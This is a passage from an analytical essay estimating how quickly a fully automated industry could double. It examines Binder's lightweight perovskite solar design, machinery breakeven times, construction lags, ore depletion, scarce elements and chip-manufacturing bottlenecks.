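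A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. The plastic sheets account for almost half of that energy. Two micrometres of aluminium oxide, which keep moisture away from the perovskite, account for another 1.2 MJ, while the perovskite itself takes only 0.3 MJ.

Binder assumes 25% efficiency and a sunny site that averages 200 W of sunlight per square metre, day and night. After 20% losses, a square metre delivers 40 W on average, so it takes a little over a day to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

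The rest of the system takes more energy than the film. The table below, scaled from Binder's figures, shows what it would take to deliver a steady kilowatt to a factory 1,000 km away.

| Part | Amount | Mass | Energy to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film panel | 38 m² | 3.8 kg | 154 MJ |
| Cables and voltage converter | | 1.6 kg | 73 MJ |
| Share of a 1,000 km power line | | about 17 kg | 499 MJ |
| Iron-air battery | 13 kWh | 29 kg | 174 MJ |
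| Total | | about 51 kg | 900 MJ |

One kilowatt takes 10.4 days to deliver 900 MJ. For comparison, the lithium-ion battery that powered a factory overnight in the earlier example took 16,000 MJ per kilowatt to make.

The iron-air battery takes so little energy to make because its main ingredient is iron ore. Charging removes the oxygen from the ore and leaves metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again in air. The largest share of that energy goes into the first charge. In normal use each iron atom gains and loses two electrons, but the iron in the ore has already lost three, so the first charge takes extra energy that the battery never returns. In use, the battery returns only about 55% of the energy put into it, so the system needs about a third more film.

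The power line takes more energy to build than everything else combined. To keep losses constant, a line twice as long needs a conductor with twice the cross-sectional area, so the conductor's mass grows with the square of the distance. With a 3,000 km line, the whole system would take 28 days to generate as much energy as it took to build.

Batteries at the solar field also make the line lighter. Without them, the line would carry no current at night and a large peak at noon. Heat loss is proportional to the square of the current, and for a simple daytime curve the average of that square is π²/4, or about 2.5, times that of a steady current with the same average. Without batteries, the line would therefore need about 2.5 times as much aluminium to keep its losses the same.

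| Design | Payback with today's processes | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days |
| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The last column keeps the same masses. Real factories can't reach the minimum, so the remaining gains from better processes are smaller than those in this column. Almost all of the improvement from today's solar farms to the 10.4-day system comes from using less material.

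### Adding the factories

These payback times leave out the smelters, chip plants and trucks that would build the system. Binder adds them step by step. Suppose one step, such as smelting the aluminium, accounts for t days of the payback time and uses equipment with a breakeven time of b days. At a growth rate of r per day, including the equipment raises that step's contribution from t to t × (1 + r × b) days.

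Adding up all 36 steps gives the full payback time:

T = T₀ + r × C

T₀, the payback time without the factories, is 10.4 days. C, the sum of t × b over all the steps, is 154 square days. Aluminium smelting contributes 46 square days because it uses a lot of energy. Making power chips uses only about 1% of the energy but contributes 17, because chip plants take 151 days to break even.

The limit r × T = 1 then gives:

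r × T₀ + r² × C = 1

r = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 0.054 per day

That is a growth rate of about 20 a year, or a doubling every 13 days. Without the factories, the doubling time would be 7 days. Allowing for the time needed to build the factories and process the materials raises Binder's estimate from 13 to 16 days.

#### The machines that make the machines

Binder's equation includes the equipment that makes the power system but not the equipment that makes that equipment, so it gives a valid but loose upper limit on growth.

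The equipment breaks even in C/T₀, or about 15 days on average. If the machines that make it also break even in 15 days, and so do the machines that make those, the payback time becomes T₀ / (1 − 15r), where r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when r times this payback time equals 1, which gives r = 1/(10.4 + 15) per day and a doubling time of about 17.5 days. This is the first section's formula, with T₀ as the payback time of the power plants and 15 days as the breakeven time of the machines.

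| Design | Doubling time, Binder's equation | Doubling time with all the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 6.7 days | 32 days |
| Used on site, with storage | 7.3 days | 14 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 19 days | 33 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 13 days | 17.5 days |

The correction makes the design with batteries faster even when the factory is next to the panels, despite the extra energy the batteries require. Factories without storage stand idle at night, which triples their average breakeven time, and the full chain of machines multiplies that delay.

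The later machines in the chain may take longer than 15 days to break even. If they took 69 days, like an ordinary machine tool running nonstop, the 1,000 km system with storage would take about 50 days to double.

Binder's own check gives a result between these figures. He valued the system's materials at 2017 prices and ran them through the US input-output tables. This replaced his specially designed factories with today's and cut the maximum growth rate to 7.8 a year, a doubling every 32 days. The result is reassuring about the factories, but it still assumes that the film, the converter and the battery work as designed.

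### How close real film panels have come

Researchers in Denmark have printed solar cells on plastic film and measured the energy used to make them. They used light-absorbing polymers instead of perovskite, but the film, the adhesive and the printing are similar. Espinosa, Hösel and colleagues (2011), in *Solar cells with one-day energy payback for the factories of the future*, argued that such cells could eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them in about a day. Their estimate assumed much higher efficiency and the use of solar heat and power in the factory, and it left out the energy needed to build the printing machines.

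Their best process at the time had an energy payback time of 0.7 years at 1% efficiency and 1.4 years at 0.5%. It used 2.1 kWh (7.7 MJ) of electricity per square metre, almost twice Binder's figure for the whole panel. Drying ovens used about 90% of that electricity. The line ran at a few metres a minute or less, so a faster one would probably use much less electricity per square metre.

In 2012 and 2013 the same group put later versions outdoors. Espinosa, Hösel and colleagues (2014), in *Large scale deployment of polymer solar cells*, found that a square metre of module took 42 MJ of primary energy to make. The modules turned only 0.8% of the sunlight falling on their total area into electricity. Including plastic tubing, cables and an inverter, the ground-based version had a calculated energy payback time of 0.74 years at a southern European site, and about 1.1 years based on its output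 in Denmark. The Danish figure relies on summer readings, so a full year of data would probably lengthen it.

Other data add little independent support. *Life cycle analyses of organic photovoltaics* (Lizin, Van Passel and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the published studies and put the best cell at 38 MJ of primary energy per square metre. But Espinosa and colleagues had noted two years earlier that the only data from semi-industrial production came from their own laboratory.

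The 42 MJ of primary energy is about 15–33 MJ of delivered energy, depending on how much electricity went into the materials. If Binder's film took that much, the payback time of his 1,000 km system would rise from 10 days to 15–23 days, and its doubling time from 17.5 to 21–26 days. A fourfold to eightfold error in the film's energy would therefore lengthen the doubling time by only about 20–50%.

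Efficiency matters far more. At 0.8%, the system would need about 30 times as much film, cabling and converters. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28%, and the Danish modules showed that a factory can print solar cells on thin plastic. Binder's design needs high efficiency and printing on thin plastic in the same product, at a scale of square kilometres.

Commercial perovskite panels are moving toward designs that combine perovskite with silicon. According to Latitude Media's *The perovskite bet that could transform solar*, the company Tandem PV stacks perovskite on silicon to reach efficiencies above 30% and has a 40-megawatt demonstration factory. Such a panel still needs a silicon wafer, so it would save little of the energy that Binder's film saves.

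### What if the parts don't last a year?

Perovskite breaks down when it gets wet, and researchers have tested the iron-based catalyst in Binder's battery for only hundreds of hours, while the system is designed to last a year. Fast growth makes both problems less serious. If a part lasts L days and the industry doubles every D days, replacing the part as it wears out multiplies the energy it requires by 1 / (1 − 2^(−L/D)).

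If industry doubles every 17.5 days, replacing film every 30 days multiplies the energy needed for film by 1.4. Film is about a sixth of the system's total, so the total rises by about 8%. A battery that lasts 500 hours adds another 15%. Even if industry doubled once a year, the energy to keep replacing 30-day film would equal only about a month of the system's output.

Robots would still have to replace short-lived parts, and the replacements would use up more of the scarce elements in the film. By Binder's figures, known caesium reserves would run out at about 60 terawatts of solar power and iodine reserves at about 70. Those limits are only about four doublings above today's average electricity supply of roughly 3.5 terawatts. Mining would also have to expand quickly, since building 18 terawatts would take 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, roughly 50 years of current production.

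Neither iodine nor caesium sets a firm limit. Seawater contains a great deal of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and perovskites without caesium should be possible. Copper is harder to avoid. Binder's table implies that known copper resources would run out before panels covered a third of the world's land, though he writes that copper would become a limit only after they covered most of it. Covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, while copper reserves would be enough for about 1,100 and all known copper resources for about 1,700.

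### A design without a prototype

Binder developed the power system with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier version of the AI model that sized the factories. He warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, but argues that the total is fairly reliable because the energy is spread over many parts. This limits the effect of random errors in individual parts, but not of missing parts, which always make the total too small.

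A prototype would show, for example, whether 11 grams of steel staples per square metre can hold the film down in a storm, and how much output falls when dust, hail or animals damage a sheet thinner than a human hair. Some of these problems might have simple solutions, but each solution would probably add mass.

Even large additions of this kind would leave the doubling time fairly short. If every part of the system and every factory took three times as much energy to build, the shortest doubling time would rise from 17.5 to 52 days. At ten times as much energy, it would be about six months, still less than half the 15 months for industry running on today's solar farms and batteries.

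The design also assumes as many robots as the work needs. Binder allows each robot as long as a human crew would take, such as 24 hours per tonne of transmission tower and 8 hours per tonne of battery. Installing enough equipment to deliver a steady kilowatt 1,000 km away then takes a little over half an hour of robot time, not counting the machine that unrolls the film. An industry doubling every 17.5 days adds about 40 kW a day for each megawatt it already has, so one robot per megawatt could do the installation.

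The robots' skill is therefore a bigger problem than their number. Some would have to put up high-voltage towers in open country as quickly as experienced crews, and others would have to run the mines and factories.

There is little published criticism of the design. A cross-post of Moorhouse's interview with Binder came with a comment about likelihood, but the comment doesn't address the engineering. Nobody appears to have published a detailed check of the film, the converter or the battery. Binder leads his summary for general readers with the slower, yearly doubling.

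### What this does for the rest of industry

Even a very light power system can't make the other machines recover the energy used to make them any faster. The table uses the previous section's low, central and high cases for machinery and changes only the power supply.

| Machinery | Breakeven time | Minimum doubling time, today's solar and batteries | Minimum doubling time, light solar system |
|---|---|---|---|
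| Low case | 45 days | 386 days | 38 days |
| Central case | 139 days | 451 days | 103 days |
| High case | 468 days | 679 days | 331 days |

With the light system, machinery accounts for over 90% of the doubling time in the central case, so improving the solar panels further would barely shorten it.

Robots could also limit how fast industry doubles. The 65 kg humanoid in the earlier estimate breaks even in 133 days. An industry made up entirely of such robots would need at least 92 days to double, even if its power plants took no energy to build.

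### Making the machines smaller

Machines can break even sooner if they use less material for the same work, and one way to achieve that is to shrink them. An engineer has proposed a self-copying machine shop called an Autofac, which would weigh 50 kg and fit into a cubic metre. He started from a full-sized shop of about 6,250 kg and made everything five times smaller in each direction, which divides the weight by 125. He estimates that it could copy itself in about five weeks:

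1. A human machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in an ordinary shop. The engineer derived this from the machines' prices and weights, and a professional machinist agreed with it.
2. Machines a fifth of the size work five times as fast, which cuts the year to about ten weeks.
3. Running day and night instead of 40 hours a week makes it four times as fast again, or about two and a half weeks.
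4. Robots are clumsier than people, so he doubles the time to about five weeks.

The second step follows from geometry. If a machine and the parts it makes are a fifth the size in every dimension, a cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part in a fifth of the time. The cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so the machine removes 1/25 as much metal per minute. But it weighs only 1/125 as much, so it removes five times as much metal per minute for each kilogram of its own mass.

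If the power it uses also falls to 1/25, its specific power rises fivefold and its breakeven time falls to a fifth. An ordinary machine tool running nonstop would break even in 14 days instead of 69. If every machine in the central case could shrink this way, an industry with the light solar system could double in about 26 days.

Small machines make small products, but some necessary products, such as ships, are large. The small machines could multiply first, then build larger machines, which would build larger ones still, so only the last few generations would be slow.

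#### What doesn't shrink

Many parts of an industry work no better when they are smaller, and some work worse:

- **Furnaces:** Heat escapes through the walls, and a furnace a fifth of the size has 1/25 of the wall area but holds only 1/125 of the metal. It loses five times as much heat per kilogram. The engineer guesses that steelmaking needs batches of at least a cubic metre, which is about seven tonnes, or enough for more than 100 Autofacs.
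- **Electric motors:** They have to be larger in proportion to the machine they drive.
- **Electronics:** A small lathe needs about as much computing to control it as a large one. If the chips stay the same size while the machine's mass falls 125-fold, they make up a much larger share of its embodied energy.
- **Power lines and panels:** The distance from the desert to the factory stays the same, and so does the sunlight per square metre.

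The Autofac avoids the first and third problems by buying its steel castings and electronics. The engineer expects its inputs, by weight, to be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. Readers objected that he had underestimated the work in the last 2%, and that good cutting tools need uncommon metals as well as ordinary steel.

The Autofac also takes its electricity from outside. The engineer estimates that it draws 3 kW, so making one copy takes about 9 GJ over five weeks, plus 1.3 GJ for the 60 kg of steel and other parts. The total is about 200 MJ per kilogram of finished machine, more than three times as much as for ordinary machinery. At 3 kW, the Autofac uses as much energy as it took to make in about 40 days.

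Building enough of today's solar panels and batteries to supply those 3 kW would take 133 GJ for every copy, 13 times the energy needed to make the machine itself. An industry of Autofacs that built its own solar farms would then need at least a year to double. With Binder's light system it could double in about five weeks, so the engineer's estimate is possible on energy grounds only if the power plants shrink along with the machines.

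#### The smallest machines

Living cells are the extreme case of small machines. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, far faster than anything in Binder's design. But they can't produce electricity, hold up a building or send energy across a continent.

Binder expects advanced nanotechnology to face the same constraints as his solar power system wherever it has to store energy overnight or send it long distances, which would keep the doubling time at weeks. If it could do all its work where the sunlight lands, the main limit on doubling time would be the thickness of the panel. In that case, considering only the energy supply, he can't rule out doubling times of several days.

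## Is energy the binding limit, or construction time, materials or know-how?

Energy is the main limit for an industry that runs on today's solar farms, because the farms take well over a year to generate the energy used to make them and their batteries. With fossil fuel or much lighter solar panels, the industry would have enough energy to double every few months or weeks, and the time needed to build factories would matter more. Known reserves of several elements would run out after four to ten doublings. Know-how is the least certain limit, above all for robots and chips, because nobody can calculate from physics how long an industry needs to learn to make them in enormous numbers.

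### What a delay does to growth

Most of the floors so far assume that new capital starts work at once. Suppose instead that it starts L years after the industry commits the materials and energy, and let k be the growth rate the industry would have without this lag. The capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago. If the industry reinvests everything, its stock of capital K grows at this rate:

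dK/dt = k × K(t − L)

Under steady growth at rate r, the stock L years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(rL), where e is again 2.718. Dividing both sides by K gives:

r = k × e^(−rL)

With k = 1/T, this is the equation given earlier for power plants that take years to build. Because r appears on both sides, it is easiest to solve by trial. With a lag of half a year and k = 1, r = 0.70 fits, because e^(−0.35) is 0.70. With the same lag and k = 20, roughly the rate for Binder's light solar system, r = 3.5 fits, because 20 × e^(−1.75) is about 3.5.

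The table gives doubling times in days. The first column of results starts from the 15-month floor for today's solar farms, batteries and machinery.

| Average lag | k = 0.56 | k = 1 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 451 | 253 | 13 |
| 1 month | 472 | 273 | 27 |
| 3 months | 511 | 310 | 48 |
| 6 months | 564 | 360 | 72 |
| 1 year | 661 | 446 | 115 |
| 2 years | 830 | 593 | 188 |

With a six-month construction lag, the slowest industry takes 25% longer to double than it would with no lag, and the fastest takes more than five times as long. More productive machines help a slow industry more than quicker construction does, but once an industry is fast enough, quicker construction helps more. At k = 1 and a six-month lag, doubling k cuts the doubling time from 360 to 223 days, while halving the lag cuts it only to 310. At k = 20, doubling k cuts it from 72 to 57 days, and halving the lag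 cuts it to 48.

### How long plants take to build

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone has built a large plant. Chip plants take two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States. Makers of the most advanced chips then spend another one to two years raising the share of chips that work. The figures for polysilicon and battery plants below are rough.

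| Plant | Time to build | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai car plant | 168 days | 3 months |
| Polysilicon plant in China | 1–1.5 years | 6–9 months |
| Battery cell plant | 1–2.5 years | 6–15 months |
| Advanced chip plant | 2–4 years, plus 1–2 years of tuning | 2–4 years |

As with reactors, the average lag is about half the building time. The chip plant's lag also includes the time spent tuning, which makes it a slight overestimate because the plant sells some chips while its engineers work on the yield.

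Robot crews working day and night could shorten most of these times, but some steps are limited by chemistry and heat. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, though builders can put some weight on it earlier. Furnaces need one to two weeks to warm up, because rapid heating cracks the brick lining. Refineries plate copper and nickel slowly, over about a week, to keep spikes from forming on the metal. Wafers for advanced chips spend around 90 days in the plant.

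Binder estimated each industry's lag from how long its products take to make, excluding the time buyers wait in a queue. Large transformers, for example, take about three months to make, although customers may wait years for them. He also assumed that AI would remove all regulatory delay and match the fastest building times ever achieved. With these lags, the growth rate of an economy without offices and other capital for human workers falls from 1.15 to 0.88 a year, so its doubling time rises from seven to about nine and a half months. A single average lag of 3.7 months would have the same effect.

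Binder's light solar system is much more sensitive to lags. They raise its doubling time only from 13 to 16 days, but the formula above gives that result only if the average lag is about five days. Binder had an AI model estimate how long each factory would take to build, and most estimates were two to three weeks, with five weeks for the hottest factories. That is roughly a tenth of the time Tesla needed in Shanghai, though Binder's plants are far simpler than a car factory.

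The next table shows what happens if the factories take longer to build, assuming that builders spend the energy evenly over the construction period. It includes the factories that make other factories, as the previous section's 17.5-day estimate did, and assumes no delay in installing the power system.

| Time to build each factory | Light solar system and its factories | Ordinary machinery powered by light solar |
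|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 days | 103 days |
| 3 weeks | 22 days | 110 days |
| 168 days | 49 days | 152 days |
| 2 years | 131 days | 279 days |

Doubling in two or three weeks therefore requires building factories in weeks. If factories were built at Tesla's speed, the light system would still double in about seven weeks, much faster than any industry doubles now.

Transport also adds delays. Using his short construction times, Binder found that even with 12 days of dead time at every link in the supply chain, the system's doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

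### Ore grades and scarce elements

Energy and construction time limit how fast an industry can grow, while ore deposits mostly limit how large it can get. An element that would run out after eight doublings would do so whether they took eight years or eight months.

Ore would get poorer before it ran out. Halving the grade roughly doubles the machinery and energy needed to dig and grind ore for each tonne of metal. Smelting takes about the same energy, because mills first concentrate the metal to a standard grade.

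Copper shows the effect most clearly. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all of that is still in use, so copying the world's capital would take about as much again. The grades and mining capital below follow Binder's estimates. The energy column assumes that digging and grinding use three quarters of today's 30 MJ/kg, and that they use more as the grade falls.

| Size of the economy | Poorest copper ore needed | Mining capital per tonne | Energy per kg of copper |
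|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 30 MJ |
| Twice today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 38 MJ |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 times | 53 MJ |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | 83 MJ |

Even the poorer ore in the last row would add little to the energy embodied in a machine. The one-tonne milling machine in the earlier example contains 30 kg of copper, so using this ore would add 1.6 GJ to the 26.5 GJ embodied in the machine's materials.

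The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that in rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can collect. Its atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals, and freeing them means breaking down the whole rock chemically, which Binder estimates takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. After little more than three doublings, the economy would be ten times today's size and close to this barrier.

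As copper ore got poorer, an automated industry would probably switch to aluminium first. An aluminium wire that carries the same current as a kilogram of copper weighs half a kilogram and embodies about 43 MJ. That is less than the copper embodies once its ore contains less than roughly 0.3% copper. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger for the same output, but bauxite, aluminium's ore, is plentiful.

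Iron ore is also plentiful, and its grades vary so little that mining capital would rise by at most 40% in a tenfold economy. Nickel would need about 2.5 times as much capital per tonne in an economy five times today's size. Binder puts all mining, including oil and gas, at about 1% of output, and so estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the economy's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

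#### When reserves run out

The light solar system uses elements that ordinary machinery hardly needs. Dividing known reserves (deposits that mines could profitably work today) by the amounts in Binder's design shows how much power each element could support. The last two columns start from today's average electricity supply of about 3.5 terawatts.

| Element | Power that reserves support | Doublings | Time at one doubling every 17.5 days |
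|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 61 TW | 4.1 | 10 weeks |
| Iodine | 69 TW | 4.3 | 11 weeks |
| Tin | 480 TW | 7.1 | 18 weeks |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 7.3 | 18 weeks |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 8.3 | 21 weeks |
| Lead | 1,600 TW | 8.8 | 22 weeks |
| Iron | 3,200 TW | 9.8 | 25 weeks |

Reserves can grow, since companies look for more when prices rise, and for most of these elements the known deposits that aren't yet profitable to mine are several times larger than reserves. But finding and opening a mine now commonly takes more than a decade. At one doubling a year, the industry would have four years to replace caesium and iodine or find more. At one doubling every 17.5 days, it would have ten weeks, and would also have to double its other mines every 17.5 days.

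Rare earths can slow growth even though they are abundant. Motor magnets that run hot contain 2–4% dysprosium, which occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths. Binder estimates that miners would have to process 50–100 kg of material for each kilogram of dysprosium. The humanoid in the earlier estimate has 2 kg of magnets, so each robot would require 2–8 kg of rare-earth oxides. A billion such robots would need 5–20 years of today's world production, but less than a tenth of known reserves.

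Oil is the only resource that Binder expects to run truly short. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, roughly as much as the world has already used. He estimates that doubling the world's capital with today's methods would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would need more than remains. Gas would last until the economy was about ten times its present size, and coal much longer. Chemical plants can turn either into liquid fuel. Climate damage would be a reason to stop burning gas and coal well before the coal ran out.

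### Know-how, and the argument about chips

Chips are the product most often named as the bottleneck. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer considers AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, and then adds capable humanoid robots. The engineer estimates that over the next two or three years, chip output would grow by 8.4–9.1% a year instead of 7%, and advanced chip output by 16.8–18.2% instead of 14%. At those rates, advanced chip output would double in about 4.1–4.5 years instead of 5.3.

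The case for construction time and know-how as the limit rests on steps in chipmaking that faster thinking can't shorten. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the EUV exposure tools that advanced chips need. Buyers wait 12 to 18 months for one, and assembly and setup take seven to nine months. Once a new plant has its machines, engineers have to run real wafers through thousands of steps, look for defects, adjust the settings and try again. A change in one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only at full volume. AI could analyse each batch almost instantly, but the next batch would still take months.

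The engineer thinks robots would add little because the most advanced plants already move and process wafers automatically and use people mainly for maintenance. A humanoid robot that fitted the wrong seal could also cause enormous losses, so plants would test robots for months before trusting them.

The engineer calls the 20–30% speed-up "ultimately a guess", and the delays don't imply growth that slow. By the formula above, an industry with a no-lag growth rate of 1 a year and a three-year lag still grows at 0.35 a year and doubles every two years. Even with a six-year lag, which allows time for ASML's suppliers to expand first, it doubles in under three years. The 14% forecast also reflects how much chipmakers expect to sell and are willing to invest. An economy with enough demand for chips could start many more plants at once.

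A reader of Binder's series expected chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by committing more resources earlier. If the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, resources committed three years early cost e^(0.59 × 3), or about six times as much. Binder also tested a larger increase, with tenfold costs for both computing and robots, and the economy still doubled in about a year and a half.

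The reader wasn't persuaded, because money may not speed up such a complicated industry. They suggested that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another reader thought that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up.

How soon chips would run short depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. At Binder's assumption of 1 petaflop, a billion robots would need about 270 million AI processors. If a wafer yields about 50 usable processors, that takes over 5 million wafers, a third of what all of TSMC's plants could make in 2024, though only some of those plants can make such chips. The memory could take another 16 million wafers at the density assumed earlier, but new chips are probably denser and would need fewer. The world's chip industry might supply all this over several years without growing. At 100 petaflops per robot, it would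 first have to grow enormously, and chips would become the main limit almost at once.

Chips would also be a serious problem for an industry that doubled every few weeks. A wafer spends 90 days in the plant, and an industry doubling every 17.5 days grows 35-fold in that time. Each joule that goes into a new wafer could have grown to 35 joules' worth of industry if it had been invested elsewhere. Cutting the 90 days to 30 would reduce that factor to a little over three. Such an industry couldn't spend a year tuning each new plant either, because it would double about 20 times in that year.

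#### Copying a plant that already works

To grow quickly, an industry would copy plants whose problems its engineers have already solved. Under its "Copy Exactly!" policy, Intel reproduced a working plant down to small details so that the new one would reach good yields sooner. AI makes such copying easier, because whatever one robot learns can pass to all the others.

But a company that has the right equipment still has to learn to run it. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, raised billions of dollars and bought machinery from experienced Asian suppliers. It made its first cell at the end of 2021 and went bankrupt in 2025 with its main plant still far below planned output. Its troubles had several causes, and difficulty learning to run the lines was a major one.

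People could fill some gaps in the robots' skills. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a little over four doublings, if the workers can learn the remaining task. The Samsung engineer says training chip-plant technicians takes eight to ten weeks for entry-level jobs and two years for a full qualification. Those times are manageable for an industry that doubles every year but far too slow for one that doubles every 17.5 days.

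Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might slow growth more than energy does, since they need long supply chains and are harder to reason about from first principles. Engineers can calculate the least aluminium a power line needs from its voltage and length, but no comparable calculation gives the fewest trial runs needed to make a good chip, or the smallest set of factories that can build a robot. His estimated doubling time of weeks covers the power system and the plants that make it, so it isn't evidence that robots or chip plants could double that fast.

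### Starting from today's economy

The growth rates given so far assume an industry that already makes the right mix of products. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few machine tools.

A simple model shows how long a new automated sector would take to overtake it. Suppose the rest of the economy gives the sector a fixed share f of its yearly output, and the sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate r. If a dollar of yearly output needs c dollars of capital, the sector matches today's economy after this many years:

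t = ln(1 + r × c/f) / r

With r = 0.59 and c = 3, roughly the American ratio, a share of 13%, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, gives 4.5 years. Cutting the share to 0.1% adds only about eight years, for a total of 12.7, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output.

Binder's detailed model follows 71 American industries and holds people's consumption at its present level. With factories on emergency hours, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because current output is small compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years to double, because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. With realistic construction lags, they take about four years. Binder puts the second doubling only two years later, when the economy has nearly the mix of industries that grows fastest.

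Scrapping shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most, because most of the surplus capital is housing and other buildings that people still use. At first the boom might even draw more people into factories, as machinery prices would rise and idle plants would reopen.

Forethought is more optimistic about the early years, arguing that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replace them. That is hard to reconcile with Binder's model, in which utilities take almost five years to grow eightfold even without construction lags. Binder assumes no improvement in production methods, so both estimates could be right only if AI greatly reduced the energy needed for each product.

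Technologies that double very quickly would also need time to grow from a small start. A one-megawatt version of the light solar system would need nearly 22 doublings to match the world's present electricity supply. That would take just over a year at 17.5 days per doubling, or almost three years if its factories take 168 days to build.

### What real industries have managed

No whole economy has come close to doubling every year, though parts of economies have. The robot, polysilicon and aircraft figures below are rounded.

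| What grew | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people have built and still use | Long-run average | 20 years |
| Industrial robots in use worldwide | 2024 | 8 years |
| Installed solar power worldwide | 2025 | 2.7 years |
| Polysilicon output in China | 2021–2023 | 1.3 years |
| Military aircraft output in the United States | 1940–1943 | 9 months |

Production of humanoid robots is probably growing faster than anything in the table. Makers shipped more than 10,000 in 2025, several times as many as the year before, but growth from such a small base is weak evidence of how fast they could build 100 million.

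The fast cases all drew on a much larger economy for steel, power and workers, which a self-sufficient industry couldn't do. But they show that construction and know-how don't rule out doubling in about a year, even with human crews. China, for example, tripled its polysilicon output in two years by building large chemical plants that take a lot of skill to run.

Solar power grows far more slowly than its energy payback times would allow. Factory capacity wasn't the obstacle either, because by 2024 manufacturers could make roughly twice as many panels as the world was installing. Demand, grid connections and finance held growth back.

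This makes observed growth a poor test of the floors. Owners of today's factories stop expanding when they run out of customers or workers, usually long before they reach a physical limit. An automated industry wouldn't run out of workers, but it might still run out of customers. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or three to four doublings. Growth beyond that would depend on new wants, military competition or owners who value growth for its own sake.

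Binder's calculations assume that machines can do all the work, so they give very little evidence about how likely an industrial explosion is, as Vasco Grilo, who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, points out. Binder also argues that slow adoption could delay the explosion but not prevent it, and that regulation would probably fail because some country would always be tempted to allow the robots. His argument about incentives is plausible, though many countries have restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops despite the gains. Those gains were much smaller than a yearly doubling of output, so these precedents don't settle whether regulation would fail.

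The table below sets out which limit binds first at each speed, assuming that owners do want to grow as fast as they can.

| Doubling time | Kind of industry | First limit | Next limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Today's solar farms, batteries and machinery | Energy payback time of the solar farms, after a few years spent making more machinery and power plants | Construction time, which adds about two to seven months |
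| Months | Today's machinery running on fossil fuel or light solar power | The machinery itself, including the time needed to build factories | Chips, if robots need a lot of computing; then oil and copper |
| Weeks | Light solar power, with all other machinery redesigned to match | Delays in construction, transport and chipmaking | Know-how for robots and chips, which nobody can yet put a number on; then caesium and iodine within about three months |
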